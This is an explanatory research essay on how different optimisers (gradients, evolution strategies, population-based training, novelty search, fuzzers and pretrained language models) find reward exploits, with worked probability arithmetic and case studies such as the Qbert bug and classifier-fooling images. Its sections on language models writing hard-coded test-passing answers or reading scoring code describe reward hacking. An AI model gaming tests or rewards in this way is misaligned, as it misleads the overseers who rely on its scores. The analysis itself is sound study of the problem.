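A second training loop can reinforce effects that come too late for the first loop to reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines systems that improve their scores by changing their own future inputs. A news recommender, for example, could raise its accuracy by learning what people like, or by driving away the people whose clicks are hard to predict. If it is rewarded only for its current prediction, it should have no incentive to drive anyone away.

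One test used a small game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next by one point. Always cooperating earns 0 per step, and always defecting earns −½. The learning rule counted only the current reward, so the intended result was defection. Cooperation would show that something in the training had responded to the future benefit.

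If c is the probability of cooperating, the long-run average reward is

c − c/2 − ½

The first term is the reward gained from the previous move, and the second is the reward lost by making the current one. The learning rule was a policy gradient, which follows only the second term because the current action can't change the previous move. It therefore lowers c, although the whole expression rises with c. The first term contributes to the slope through E[∇R], which a policy gradient leaves out.

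Agents trained this way almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then put the same learning rule inside population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and frequent selection, agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward and the inner learning rule had not changed.

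A supervised version, trained by backpropagation, gave a similar result. The task was to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Predicting zero for both was best for a model that did not influence the numbers, but predicting more than 0.5 for one made the other perfectly predictable on the next step. Population-based training often produced models that exploited this effect, while ordinary training did not.

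Cooperation appeared even when selection took place after every step, so it can't be explained only by selection acting after several steps, when the benefit of earlier cooperation has arrived. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection favoured cooperators because an agent's successive actions are correlated. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, and so is collecting the benefit. A steady cooperator earns 0 on each step and a steady defector earns −½, so selection favours the cooperator on current reward alone.

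Two control experiments support these explanations. When the researchers replaced population-based selection with an outer policy gradient that summed reward across steps, cooperation appeared only if the outer loop covered more than one step. They also tried Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action and usually picks the better one, with no outer loop. The agent mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, apparently because successive moves were correlated. It always defected without an artificial starting condition, so the experiment shows that a single loop can fail but not that it often does.

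As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the benefit of cooperating went to another learner. In most settings this reduced cooperation almost to its level under ordinary training, but with ten learners and selection at every step, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The remedy did not work in their simulated news service, where showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic and users became more or less loyal to the service depending on what it showed them. Population-based training selected recommenders for accuracy every ten steps. Accuracy improved faster than with ordinary training, but the users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. At equal accuracy, selection produced more change than ordinary training among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, and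 less among weaker ones. The simulation shows that adding selection can increase such changes even when the measure of success stays the same. It can't show how much real recommenders alter their users, because the effects of recommendations on users were built in.

Developers often select among gradient-trained models, although population-based training is unusual. Krueger and colleagues count methods for choosing between models as outer loops. Saving several checkpoints (copies of a model from different points in training) and releasing the one with the best test results is also selection on a measured score. If the test lasts longer than a training episode, or runs on different hardware, this selection can favour effects that the gradient could not reflect.

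Choosing the best model once is much weaker than evolving a population. If ten independent models differ at random in some effect, and the choice depends entirely on that effect, the best of the ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the gain is usually smaller. Population-based training has a stronger effect because it copies the winners' parameters, continues training them and selects again. Developers also repeat selection, but more slowly, when they start each new model from the checkpoint they chose last time.

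## How widely each method searches

Selection can favour an exploit only after some candidate has used it. A method can try many candidates and still reach only a narrow range of solutions. Thompson's evolutionary run tried about 250,000 circuits, but for most of the run they were closely related. The common claim that evolution is better at finding exploits because it searches broadly, while gradient methods look only at their immediate surroundings, confuses the number of candidates tried with the range of solutions reached.

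### The arithmetic of discovery

Suppose each candidate has probability p of using an exploit, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n candidates uses it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each candidate independently has a probability p = 0.0001 of using the exploit, a search of n = 1,000 candidates has about a 9.5% chance of finding it. That chance reaches 50% at about 6,900 candidates and 95% at about 30,000. When p is small, the chance depends almost entirely on p times n, so a method that tries ten times as many candidates has about the same chance of success if the exploit is ten times rarer among them.

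Partial gains usually matter more than the number of candidates, n. Suppose the exploit consists of two independent steps, each with probability 0.01. If the score rises only when a candidate takes both steps, p is 0.0001 and 1,000 candidates give the same 9.5% chance as before. But if the first step raises the score on its own, selection can keep it, and the search then needs only the second. The chance of getting both steps within 1,000 candidates is then about 99.95%, provided the search never loses the first step after finding it. Without the partial gain, the search would need about 76,000 candidates to reach the same chance. With four steps, the search needs an average of about 100 million candidates if the score rises only for the full set, and about 400 if every step raises it.

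Thompson's mutation rate shows how severe this limit can be. At 2.7 mutations per 1,800-bit string, each bit has a 0.0015 chance of flipping in each offspring. Leaving crossover aside, one particular bit flips somewhere among the 49 offspring about once every 14 generations. Two particular bits flip together in the same offspring about once every 9,000 generations, which is longer than the whole run of 5,000. Three particular bits flip together about once every six million generations.

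Many different changes may do the same job, which raises p. Thompson makes this point when he recommends letting evolution solve a problem in as many ways as possible. But a run of this size could not have reached a complicated circuit in one jump, and Thompson stresses that the evaluation has to provide a path of very small improvements.

Gradient methods also benefit from partial gains. A smooth slope is a long series of tiny gains, and a method that computes or estimates the slope can follow them without waiting for a candidate to find each one by chance. Searching widely matters most when no such series of gains leads to a solution.

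### Qbert, Seaquest and Enduro

The Atari experiments with canonical ES are a useful test because the same procedure found a bug in one game and got stuck in others. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained a network with 1.7 million parameters. In each iteration, they ran 798 noisy copies of the network for one episode each and kept the best 50. The network always chose its highest-rated action, so the variety in play came from the parameter noise and from up to 30 idle moves at the start of each game.

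Even with a population of 798, the search is narrow because all the copies surround a single point. Their noise covers at most 798 independent directions out of 1.7 million, and the next iteration starts from one point again.

In Qbert, the player hops between platforms. One trained agent finished the first level and then jumped around, seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the second level. Instead, for reasons Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't know, the platforms began to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million points within the episode limit.

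The agent could not do this reliably. The researchers tested the same network in 30 games with different starting conditions, and it scored low in 22 of them. Its average score was about 263,000, with a standard deviation of 433,000.

The bug also appeared late in training. When the researchers saved networks a fifth of the way through, the best average in Qbert was only 8,275. By the end, the other two runs with the same settings averaged about 16,700 and 5,100, and none of the three runs with OpenAI's version of ES averaged more than 12,775. Finding the bug in one of three runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

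The update rule affects how such a bug spreads once a copy finds it. Canonical ES uses only the order of the scores, so a million-point game counts the same as any other first place. The published formula gives the top copy about 8% of the weight in each update, so the search moves only part of the way towards that copy. Later copies have to keep finding the bug for it to spread.

Another Qbert agent found a loophole in the scoring. It waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but the points for the kill earned it a new one, and it repeated the cycle instead of finishing the level.

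ES did much less well in Seaquest, where the agent controls a submarine. In most runs it learned to dive to the bottom and shoot left and right until it ran out of oxygen. The three canonical ES runs averaged about 950, 1,200 and 2,850 points. In Enduro, a driving game, most runs learned to accelerate down the middle of the road and bounce off the cars in front. Chrabaszcz and colleagues think such solutions are hard for ES to leave because they are easy to reach and already score far above random play.

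Surfacing for oxygen is like the first step of a two-step exploit, because an agent has to give up reward for a while to do it, as Stanley and Clune (2017) explain in *Welcoming the Era of Deep Neuroevolution*. A copy that surfaces but doesn't use the extra time well ranks below the copies that stay down and shoot. If selection removes these intermediate copies, having 798 copies doesn't help much.

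The study by Chrabaszcz and colleagues can't show that reinforcement learning would have missed the Qbert bug. They compared their agents' play with that of reinforcement-learning agents, but they trained agents only with two kinds of evolution strategy. A fair test would train evolutionary and reinforcement-learning agents on the same game with the same reward and a similar amount of computing.

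The reward also differed. Reinforcement-learning programs for Atari sometimes clip rewards, capping each one so that large and small gains count the same, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not. In Space Invaders, their best agent hit the valuable mother-ship every time it appeared. Clipping would weaken the incentive to aim for it under any search method. In Breakout, the best ES agent tunnelled through one side of the wall and let the ball bounce around behind it, much as the best reinforcement-learning agents do.

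### Gaps, ridges and random search

In other experiments from the same period, each method did better on some problems. Stanley and Clune describe simple landscapes where ES crosses a narrow gap of low scores that stops ordinary gradient-following, and others where ES stalls on a narrowing path that gradient-following gets through easily.

Both results follow from the width of the noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and better scores begin 0.05 away, on the far side of a dip. About 31% of the copies land beyond the dip, so ES can detect the better scores there. A gradient measured at the current point shows only that the score falls toward the dip.

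Now suppose a high score requires ten parameters all to stay within 0.1 of their present values. Each parameter stays in range in about 68% of copies, but all ten do in only about 2%. The copies are spread too widely to follow such a narrow path, while a gradient method can follow it with small steps. So a gradient method has the advantage when reaching an exploit requires many parameters to stay precisely set, and ES does when the exploit lies just past a dip in the score.

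Random search is the broadest method because it draws each network independently and never builds on earlier ones. Stanley and Clune report that on some Atari games it substantially outperformed ES and two standard reinforcement-learning methods, one of them a policy gradient. On those games, good networks must be common enough for random draws to find them without partial gains to build on. But random search never beat a simple genetic algorithm, which keeps its best networks. On the game Frostbite, the genetic algorithm scored 10,500, while ES and the two reinforcement-learning methods all scored below 1,000.

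Stanley and Clune also suggest that large networks are less likely to get trapped than small ones, because search seems to become easier as the number of parameters grows. If so, local search in a network with millions of parameters is less likely to get trapped than pictures of hills and valleys suggest, though the Seaquest agents show that it still can.

### Drift in a converged population

A genetic algorithm starts more broadly than ES, with candidates scattered across the search space. Thompson's run began with fifty random strings, which differed from each other in about 900 of their 1,800 bits. But the population had converged before its score began to rise, which, as Thompson notes, goes against conventional thinking about genetic algorithms.

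Convergence doesn't require selection. In a population of fifty, some strings leave no offspring by chance, and over time one ancestor's copy of each bit replaces all the others. This takes about 100 generations on average, according to a standard result in population genetics, and selection makes it faster. The initial variety was therefore probably gone long before generation 650, when the circuit first made clear progress.

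Harvey and Thompson (1996), in *Through the labyrinth evolution finds a way*, analysed how the population reached a working circuit. They found that it stayed highly converged but travelled a long way through the space of possible strings. They suggested that neutral networks may have been crucial. A neutral network is a set of strings that have the same score and are connected by mutations, so the population can move through it without having to pass through lower-scoring strings.

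However large a population is, neutral changes spread through all of it at the rate they arise in a single member. At Thompson's mutation rate, a given neutral bit would change throughout the population about once every 670 generations. As a rough estimate, if half the bits were neutral at any one time, the population would accumulate about 1,350 changes in a thousand generations, while its members stayed similar to one another. Copying the best string unchanged into each generation would slow this somewhat.

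Drift makes some two-step changes much more likely to occur within a given time. Two particular bits flip together only about once in 9,000 generations. But if the first flip is neutral, it can spread by chance and remain in the population until the second occurs, which cuts the typical wait to several hundred generations. If the first flip lowers the score, selection tends to remove it, and the wait is long again.

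*Neutral Genotype-Phenotype Mappings for Improved Evolutionary Search* (2000) notes that a population could in principle occupy several peaks at once and combine their strengths, but selection and random drift constantly erode the diversity this would need. Neutral mutations instead let a population move along ridges of equal score. Raman and Wagner (2010), in *The evolvability of programmable hardware*, explain that this helps in biology because many new forms lie close to different points on a large neutral network, so a population that moves along the network gets access to different forms.

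Harvey and Thompson suggest that neutral networks are important, but a single successful run can't establish this. Later work on simulated digital circuits tests the idea more directly. *Evolving Graphs with Semantic Neutral Drift* (2018) added mutations that rewrite the working part of a circuit without changing what it computes. These mutations helped in some circumstances, depending on the kind of rewriting. An otherwise worse encoding could even be worth choosing if it made useful drift possible.

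Gradient methods drift less where the score is flat, because they have no slope to follow. Canonical ES still drifts there, because it has to select 50 of its 798 copies even when they all tie.

### Novelty search

Novelty search is a deliberate remedy for narrow search. Instead of asking how well a candidate scores, the program asks how different its behaviour is from what earlier candidates did. The experimenter first chooses a description of behaviour, such as the place where a robot ends up. The program stores past descriptions and computes

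novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

where the d's are the distances from the new behaviour to the k most similar ones on record. If k is 3 and the nearest earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 6 metres away, the novelty is 3. Selection then favours the candidates with the highest novelty. As the record fills up, familiar behaviour earns less and less, so the population has to keep moving on.

Rewarding agents for behaving differently from one another, as novelty search does, removes the penalty for steps that lower the ordinary score. In one task that Stanley and Clune describe, a simulated walker must run as far forward as it can, with a trap straight ahead. Ordinary ES runs into the trap and never learns to leave it, because leaving means giving up forward progress for a while. When the researchers trained several agents and rewarded them for differing in behavior, one found a way around the trap.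 With the same change, the Seaquest agent learned to surface for oxygen. Adding novelty search to a genetic algorithm also solved a task with misleading rewards on which both the plain genetic algorithm and ES had failed.

Plain evolution needs an added reward for novelty because it does not search broadly on its own. A programmer can add the same kind of reward to a policy gradient, as a bonus for unfamiliar states.

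Novelty search could make exploits easier to find, because a simulator bug often produces behaviour unlike anything on record. How much it helps depends on how behaviour is described. If behaviour is described by a robot's final position, a collision bug that throws the robot across the room gets a high novelty score. A bug that only changes the recorded reward adds nothing to that score, however large the reward.

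### Bug finders guided by mutation and by gradients

Software testers look for unmodelled channels on purpose. A fuzzer is a program that runs another program on huge numbers of altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. Many fuzzers work much like a genetic algorithm. They keep a collection of inputs, mutate them, and add a mutant to the collection if it makes the tested program run code that no earlier input had reached. Testers usually measure the code reached in edges, which are jumps from one block of code to another.

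Rewarding a fuzzer for reaching new edges, rather than only for crashes, lets it build on partial progress. Suppose a bug can be reached only if four bytes of the input have one particular value. A random guess succeeds once in about 4.3 billion tries. But if the program compares the bytes one at a time, the fuzzer can keep any input that gets one comparison further. Each byte then takes about 256 tries on average, so all four take about 1,000, provided the fuzzer is changing the right byte.

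*NEUZZ* (2018) replaces much of the guesswork with a gradient. A real program is full of jumps, so backpropagating through it gives little useful information. NEUZZ instead trains a neural network, called a surrogate model, to predict from an input's bytes which edges the program will take. It uses the network's gradient to find the bytes most likely to affect a chosen edge and concentrates its changes there. It then runs the real program on the altered inputs, so a wrong prediction wastes time but can't produce a false crash.

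NEUZZ's developers say it found more bugs and covered more edges than ten other fuzzers. This doesn't settle which kind of guidance is better, because the developers made the comparison themselves and *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller, 2023) has since re-evaluated the technique.

Any such comparison has to include the computing time for training the surrogate, which a simple fuzzer can use to run more inputs. If a gradient-guided fuzzer runs a tenth as many inputs, they have to be ten times as productive on average to match the simple fuzzer's results.

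The surrogate also learns only from inputs that have already been run, so it has no positive example for a branch that no input has reached. Its gradient can still help with the branches on the way, which gives it an advantage in following a path but not in finding an isolated bug. Mutation has the same difficulty with isolated bugs, so even a clear win for NEUZZ would not show that gradients search more widely.

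### Exploits learned from text

In all these cases the search starts with no knowledge of the exploit, whereas a language model has knowledge from pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns to predict a huge body of text. That text includes discussions of software bugs and of programs written to pass tests without solving the problem, so the model can write a complete exploit on its first attempt at a task.

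Suppose an exploit takes 20 tokens to write, where a token is a word or part of a word, and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A program that picks tokens at random would produce that exact sequence with a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴, too low for any feasible number of samples to find it. If a pretrained model gives each correct token an average probability of 0.7, the whole sequence has a probability of about 0.0008. With 64 answers to each of 100 prompts, or 6,400 answers in total, the chance of seeing it at least once is over 99%. These numbers are only illustrative, but pretraining can easily raise the chance of finding an exploit far more by increasing p, the probability per sample, than any realistic increase in n, the number of samples, could.

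Pretraining also removes the need for a chain of small gains. Evolution had to improve Thompson's circuit over thousands of generations because a nearly complete circuit was the only practical starting point for a complete one. A language model that has read about returning hard-coded answers can try the complete method immediately, even if every partial version would fail the tests, and training then only has to make the model use it more often.

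A model may also work out an exploit it has never read about, for instance by reading the code that scores its answer and noticing a mistake. That takes several steps, but they all happen within one answer, so training doesn't have to reward each one separately.

Pretraining helps much less with channels that nobody has described and the model can't inspect. Text about electronics would not reveal which unwired cell on Thompson's chip mattered, so finding it would still take measurement and repeated trials. Pretraining can also make exploits rarer if they require output that looks nothing like ordinary text or code.

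The coding experiments by Deng, Bie and Ponomareva showed that an exploit with a high starting p won't necessarily dominate training soon. Whether it does also depends on how strongly the updates reinforce it relative to everything else that earns reward.

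## Which solutions each method favours

Pretraining makes some exploits much more likely than others before any reward arrives. Other search methods are also biased, both by their encoding and by their update rule, which determines how the search moves from one candidate to the next.

Suppose many settings of θ earn a high score but behave in different ways. Let f be one such behaviour, and let V(f) be the share of high-scoring settings that produce it. If P(f) is the probability that a run ends with f, then

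P(f) = V(f) · B(f)

where B(f) is whatever factor makes the equation true. V depends on the encoding and the score, while B depends on the update rule and the starting point. If B is 1 for every behaviour, the search amounts to picking at random among the settings that score well.

The tangle in Thompson's circuit is weak evidence that evolution itself favours tangled designs, because his encoding gave modular designs no advantage. Each cell had its own 18 bits, and the encoding had no instruction for repeating a block elsewhere. A block of four cells took 72 bits, and evolution had to find another 72 separately to make a second copy.

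### Three ways to fool a classifier

A better test varies the encoding and the update rule while keeping the same kind of score. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for pictures that an image classifier would assign to a given class with high confidence, using that confidence as the score. They had hoped for recognisable pictures but mostly got ones that people could not recognise. Every method could reach this flaw in the score, because backpropagation gives the derivative of the classifier's confidence with respect to each pixel.

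One evolutionary search used a direct encoding, which stored each brightness or colour value as a separate number. For ImageNet classes, a picture had 256 × 256 pixels with three numbers each, or 196,608 in total. The numbers began as random noise and mutated independently.

Another search evolved compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs), which take a pixel's position as input and output its colour. If a CPPN passes the horizontal position through a bell-shaped function, the picture gets left–right symmetry, while a sine function makes it repeat. One mutation can therefore change the whole picture in a regular way.

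Both evolutionary searches kept the best picture so far for each class, and a mutated picture replaced the current best in any class where it scored higher. Nguyen and colleagues also ran gradient ascent, which used backpropagation to adjust all the pixels in the direction that raised confidence.

On handwritten digits, both evolutionary searches reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with pictures that people would not recognise as digits. The two searches differed in success on the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

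| Search | Confidence on ImageNet classes | Appearance of the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution, direct encoding | Median 21.59% after 20,000 generations; at least 99% for 45 classes | Mostly like television static |
| Evolution, CPPN encoding | Median 88.11% after 5,000 generations | Regular, often repeating patterns |
| Gradient ascent on pixels | 99.99%, where the program stopped | Mostly unrecognisable, with blurry features of the class |

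The table exaggerates the difference in search effort. In the direct encoding, each number's chance of mutating started at 10% and halved every 1,000 generations. If the halving continued throughout, a new picture had about one changed number out of 196,608 by generation 14,000, and later pictures usually had none. The direct search may have stalled partly because its mutations had almost stopped. We also cannot rank gradient ascent against the two medians, because the program stopped when it reached 99.99%.

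The CPPN pictures often contained something distinctive of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball or a grid of buttons for a remote control. Many repeated the same element. When the researchers removed some of the copies, the confidence score often fell slightly, so the repetition, which this encoding produces easily, also raised the score.

Direct evolution and gradient ascent both worked on pixels but produced different images. One likely reason is that mutation changes scattered pixels independently, while a gradient step changes all the pixels together, according to the features the classifier responds to. Gradient ascent also had a different starting point, the average ImageNet image with a little noise added, so the update rule may not explain the whole difference.

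Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fooling pictures are easy to find because a classifier divides the space of all possible pictures among its classes, and photographs fill only a small part of it. A picture can lie deep inside the region labelled "starfish" and still be far from any photograph of a starfish. Separate evolutionary runs produced different kinds of picture for the same class, which suggests that evolution can reach each class in many ways.

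The CPPN encoding didn't force the pictures to be unrecognisable. On Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred CPPN pictures by choosing the ones they liked, people produced recognisable faces, animals and objects. Selecting pictures by a classifier's confidence instead usually produced unrecognisable ones.

The encoding also affected how well a defence worked. The researchers added 9,000 CPPN fooling pictures to the ImageNet training data as an extra class and trained a new classifier. When they evolved CPPN pictures against it, the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the new classifier also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures in the extra class. It had learned to detect features common to CPPN pictures, so we can't assume it would resist fooling pictures made with another encoding. On handwritten digits, 15 rounds of the same defence did not help.

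Some of the exploits were specific to one classifier. When Nguyen and colleagues showed pictures evolved for one ImageNet classifier to another that differed only in its random starting weights, about 64% received the same label, but only about 6% received it with at least 99% confidence from both. When the two classifiers had different architectures, about 17% to 21% of the pictures kept their label. The researchers used CPPN pictures for these comparisons, so we can't tell from the results whether evolution or gradient ascent finds exploits that transfer better.

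### Settings whose neighbours also score well

ES has its own bias towards solutions that still score well when noise is added to θ, because it raises the average score of many noisy copies of θ. Suppose a policy has one parameter. An exploit scores 10, but only within 0.01 of one value, while an ordinary solution scores 8 over a wide range. With noise of standard deviation 0.02, only about 38% of copies centred on the exploit land within its range. If the others score nothing, the exploit's average is about 3.8, and ES favours the ordinary solution. With noise of 0.002, nearly every copy lands within range, and ES favours the exploit.

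ES may settle on a setting that does not itself score well. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* demonstrates this with a score that rises towards the centre but drops to zero in a hole there. With noise of 0.16, ES settled in the middle of the hole, because most copies landed in the high-scoring area around it. With noise of 0.002, it stopped at the edge of the hole, much as ordinary gradient-following did.

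The same researchers found that humanoid walkers were more robust when trained by ES than by policy gradients. Each walker used a network with about 167,000 weights, trained by ES, a genetic algorithm, or Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a policy-gradient method. Each method produced ten networks that scored about 6,000, the threshold for a competent walk.

The researchers then made 1,000 noisy copies of each network and tested every copy 100 times. They measured robustness as the median copy's score divided by the original network's score. With noise of standard deviation 0.02, the size used in ES training, the ES networks were more robust than both the genetic algorithm's and TRPO's. Differences that large would arise by luck less than 1% of the time.

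Not every evolutionary method favours robust solutions. The genetic algorithm's networks were significantly less robust than TRPO's, even under the much smaller mutations used to train them. Those mutations had a standard deviation of 0.00224, because larger ones too rarely preserved a good walk for the genetic algorithm to make progress. High mutation rates can favour robust solutions when evolution doesn't copy its best candidate unchanged into the next generation, because a fragile parent has few successful offspring.

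The experiment measured robustness to changes in the weights, not to a slippery floor, a heavier body or a corrected simulator. The researchers leave open whether the two kinds of robustness go together. A walker might, for example, gain speed from a collision bug. If the bug works for a wide range of weights, ES can easily keep it, and every noisy copy may walk fast, but all the copies can fail when someone fixes the bug. Averaging over weight noise penalises an exploit for needing precise weights, but not for depending on a particular simulator.

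### Does gradient descent choose the simple network?

Supervised networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses backpropagation on small random batches of examples. A large network could fit its training data in many ways that fail on new data, but trained networks often do well in practice. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives the usual explanation, that gradient-based training itself favours solutions that generalise. In the notation above, B is large for these solutions.

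Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, argue that V already accounts for most of SGD's preference among solutions. Suppose three behaviours fit the training data, and random weights produce them with probabilities of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁸. About 98% of the random networks that fit the data then show the first behaviour. If SGD also reaches that behaviour about 98% of the time, the update rule has added almost nothing, but if SGD reaches it only half the time, the update rule matters a good deal.

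To compare the two, Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, mostly on small two-class tasks, and stopped each one when it made no training errors. They counted two networks as behaving alike if both gave the same labels to a set of test examples. For random networks, they estimated V with Gaussian processes, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

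The estimates of V varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the behaviours with the largest values tended to be simple and accurate. SGD mostly reached those behaviours, with probabilities close to the estimates. This held for several architectures and SGD variants. But changing the optimiser or the batch size produced small, measurable differences, so B was close to 1 but not exactly 1.

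In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues trained networks without gradients. One of their methods, guess-and-check, draws random weights until a network labels every training example correctly. Another, pattern search, tries changes to the weights, guided only by the resulting loss. With few training examples, such methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

Guess-and-check is practical only on small datasets. The slides for *Loss Landscapes are all you need* (2023) include a test on 16 handwritten digits from two classes. If each label were a coin flip, one random network in 65,536 would get all 16 right. For 1,000 examples in ten classes, the odds would be one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Networks favour simple labellings, so the true odds are better, but guess-and-check still quickly becomes impractical as the data grow. On sets of 100 to 1,000 examples, the slides instead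 compare SGD with pattern search and a random greedy search. These two searches build on earlier candidates, so they don't sample at random and may have biases of their own.

There is some theoretical support for both sides. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which the product of a chain of matrices has to match the training data. Guess-and-check generalises worse as the matrices get wider and better as the chain gets longer, so results from one shape of network may not carry over to another.

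Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network drawn uniformly at random from all those that fit the training data. They prove that it generalises if a smaller network can explain the data. Let w and d be the width and depth of the small network, W and D those of the large one, and n the number of training examples. Then, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the probability of a wrong prediction is at most about

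w · d · W · D / n

For example, if w = 5, d = 3, W = 100 and D = 10, the numerator is 15,000, while the large network has about 90,000 weights. A small network fits inside a large one in an enormous number of ways, and those copies take up far more of weight space than the badly generalising networks that also fit the data.

The proof shows that a random choice can work well even if the selection rule doesn't favour simple networks, but not that SGD makes the same choice. Together, the proof and the experiments are strong evidence that much of the bias comes from the architecture, but the matrix results are a good reason to doubt that all of it does.

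We can't tell from this how often each method relies on a shortcut. If a camera's lens errors or compression settings predict the label in both the training and the test data, a network that uses them can give the same answers as one that recognises the object. Mingard and colleagues' method would count both networks as having the same behaviour. To separate them, someone would have to train networks with and without gradients, then remove the shortcut and compare how much accuracy each group lost.

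### Evolution's bias towards simplicity

The argument about random networks has a close parallel in biology. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) propose that random mutation tends to produce simple forms before natural selection acts. Their *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022) describes the variation that arises as strongly biased towards forms with simple descriptions. Ard Louis co-wrote both this work and the paper by Mingard and colleagues.

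The reasoning starts with a monkey typing zeros and ones at random. Its chance of typing any particular 100-digit string is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, whether the string is regular or not. Suppose the monkey types computer programs instead. If a 20-bit program prints "01" fifty times, the monkey has a 2⁻²⁰ chance of typing it, or about one in a million. An irregular string has no such short program, so it remains extremely unlikely.

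Genes can work like programs when they describe how to grow a form. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* gives the example of protein complexes. It takes less information to describe how the parts of a symmetrical complex bond, so random mutation is more likely to produce one. The paper finds the same bias in biomorphs, the figures that Richard Dawkins's program grows from a short list of genes.

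This bias comes from the encoding. In the direct image encoding, the list of numbers is the picture. A plain grey square and one particular screen of static each correspond to exactly one list, so random numbers are equally likely to produce either. A CPPN draws regular pictures easily because one small network determines every pixel. In the equation P = V · B, evolution's simplicity bias is part of V, the factor to which Mingard and colleagues attributed most of the bias in neural networks.

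A bias towards simplicity can favour an exploit as easily as the intended solution. Twitching a small body part very fast, as Karl Sims's virtual swimmers did, probably takes less information to describe than a coordinated swimming stroke. If so, evolution or any other search would find the twitch sooner if it used an encoding that favours simple behaviour.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

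Two networks can also produce the same output while working very differently internally. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took a CPPN from Picbreeder that draws a skull and trained a second network by SGD to copy the picture. The second network had the same layers and unit types but started with random weights, and its picture looked identical to the original.

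A CPPN takes a position as input, so the researchers could draw each internal unit's activity as a picture. The Picbreeder network contained only 24 distinct patterns. Left–right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the SGD network, the earlier layers held irregular patterns, and left–right symmetry appeared only in the final layer.

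Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing some weights opened the mouth or made one eye wink while the picture remained a skull. In the SGD network, changing a weight produced only meaningless distortions. They call the SGD network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job on the left and right, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others.

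This property differs from the robustness of ES. Small changes to the weights of an ES solution leave its score high, whatever the network does inside, while small changes to the weights of the Picbreeder skull network alter the picture in ways that make sense to people.

Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery explains much of the contrast. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull, and later versions inherited it. Picbreeder's networks also began small and grew as evolution added units, whereas SGD trained a network of fixed size directly on the finished picture.

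An earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley suggests that pursuing a fixed goal causes at least part of the disorder in networks, under evolution as well as SGD. They used the same evolutionary algorithm, but with a Picbreeder picture as a fixed target and no human choosing. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues cite this experiment, draw the same conclusion, and expect evolutionary algorithms with a single objective to produce fractured representations.

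The evidence has other limits. Each network draws one small picture, and the paper examines only three Picbreeder pictures in depth. The SGD network used an architecture derived from the evolved one, because SGD failed to reproduce the picture with the original wiring. The researchers chose which weight changes to show in the paper, although they published the full set. They also chose celebrated pictures from Picbreeder, where people kept what they liked, so the evolved networks had gone through a selection that the SGD networks had not.

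Kumar and colleagues suggest that language models may have the same problem. GPT-3, for example, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed on chickens, ducks and geese. Such errors are consistent with duplicated internal procedures, but they could have other causes. The later GPT-4 did not make this error.

The later paper *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also takes its well-organised networks from Picbreeder, and *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) returns to a Picbreeder butterfly before examining grokking, a late shift in training from memorising examples to learning a general rule. These experiments concern internal organisation, and the skull networks were not exploiting anything. If the contrast did extend to exploits, an exploit might be harder to remove from a fractured network, because changing the weights behind it would disturb other behaviour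 too.

### The optimiser or the objective

Some apparent effects of the optimiser come from its objective. A gradient method could aim for much the same average as ES by adding noise to the weights during training. The skulls also differ in both optimiser and goal, since one was trained by SGD towards a fixed goal and the other evolved through an open-ended search. Woolley and Stanley got bloated networks when they evolved towards fixed goals, which suggests that the goal matters more than the optimiser.

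The clearest evidence for an effect of the update rule is that, on the humanoid, networks trained with TRPO tolerated noise in their weights better than those trained with the genetic algorithm. Both methods trained the same network for the same reward, and neither was rewarded for tolerating this noise. Even this comparison is imperfect, because TRPO varies the network's actions during training while the genetic algorithm varies its weights.

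This suggests that the score determines whether an exploit is rewarded, while the encoding and the update rule influence which exploit the search finds. All three searches in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment fooled the classifier, one with static, one with repeated patterns and one with blurry fragments. Switching from evolution to gradient ascent would not have solved the problem, because an image could still get a high confidence score without being recognisable.

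## Evolution strategies and gradient training compared on language models

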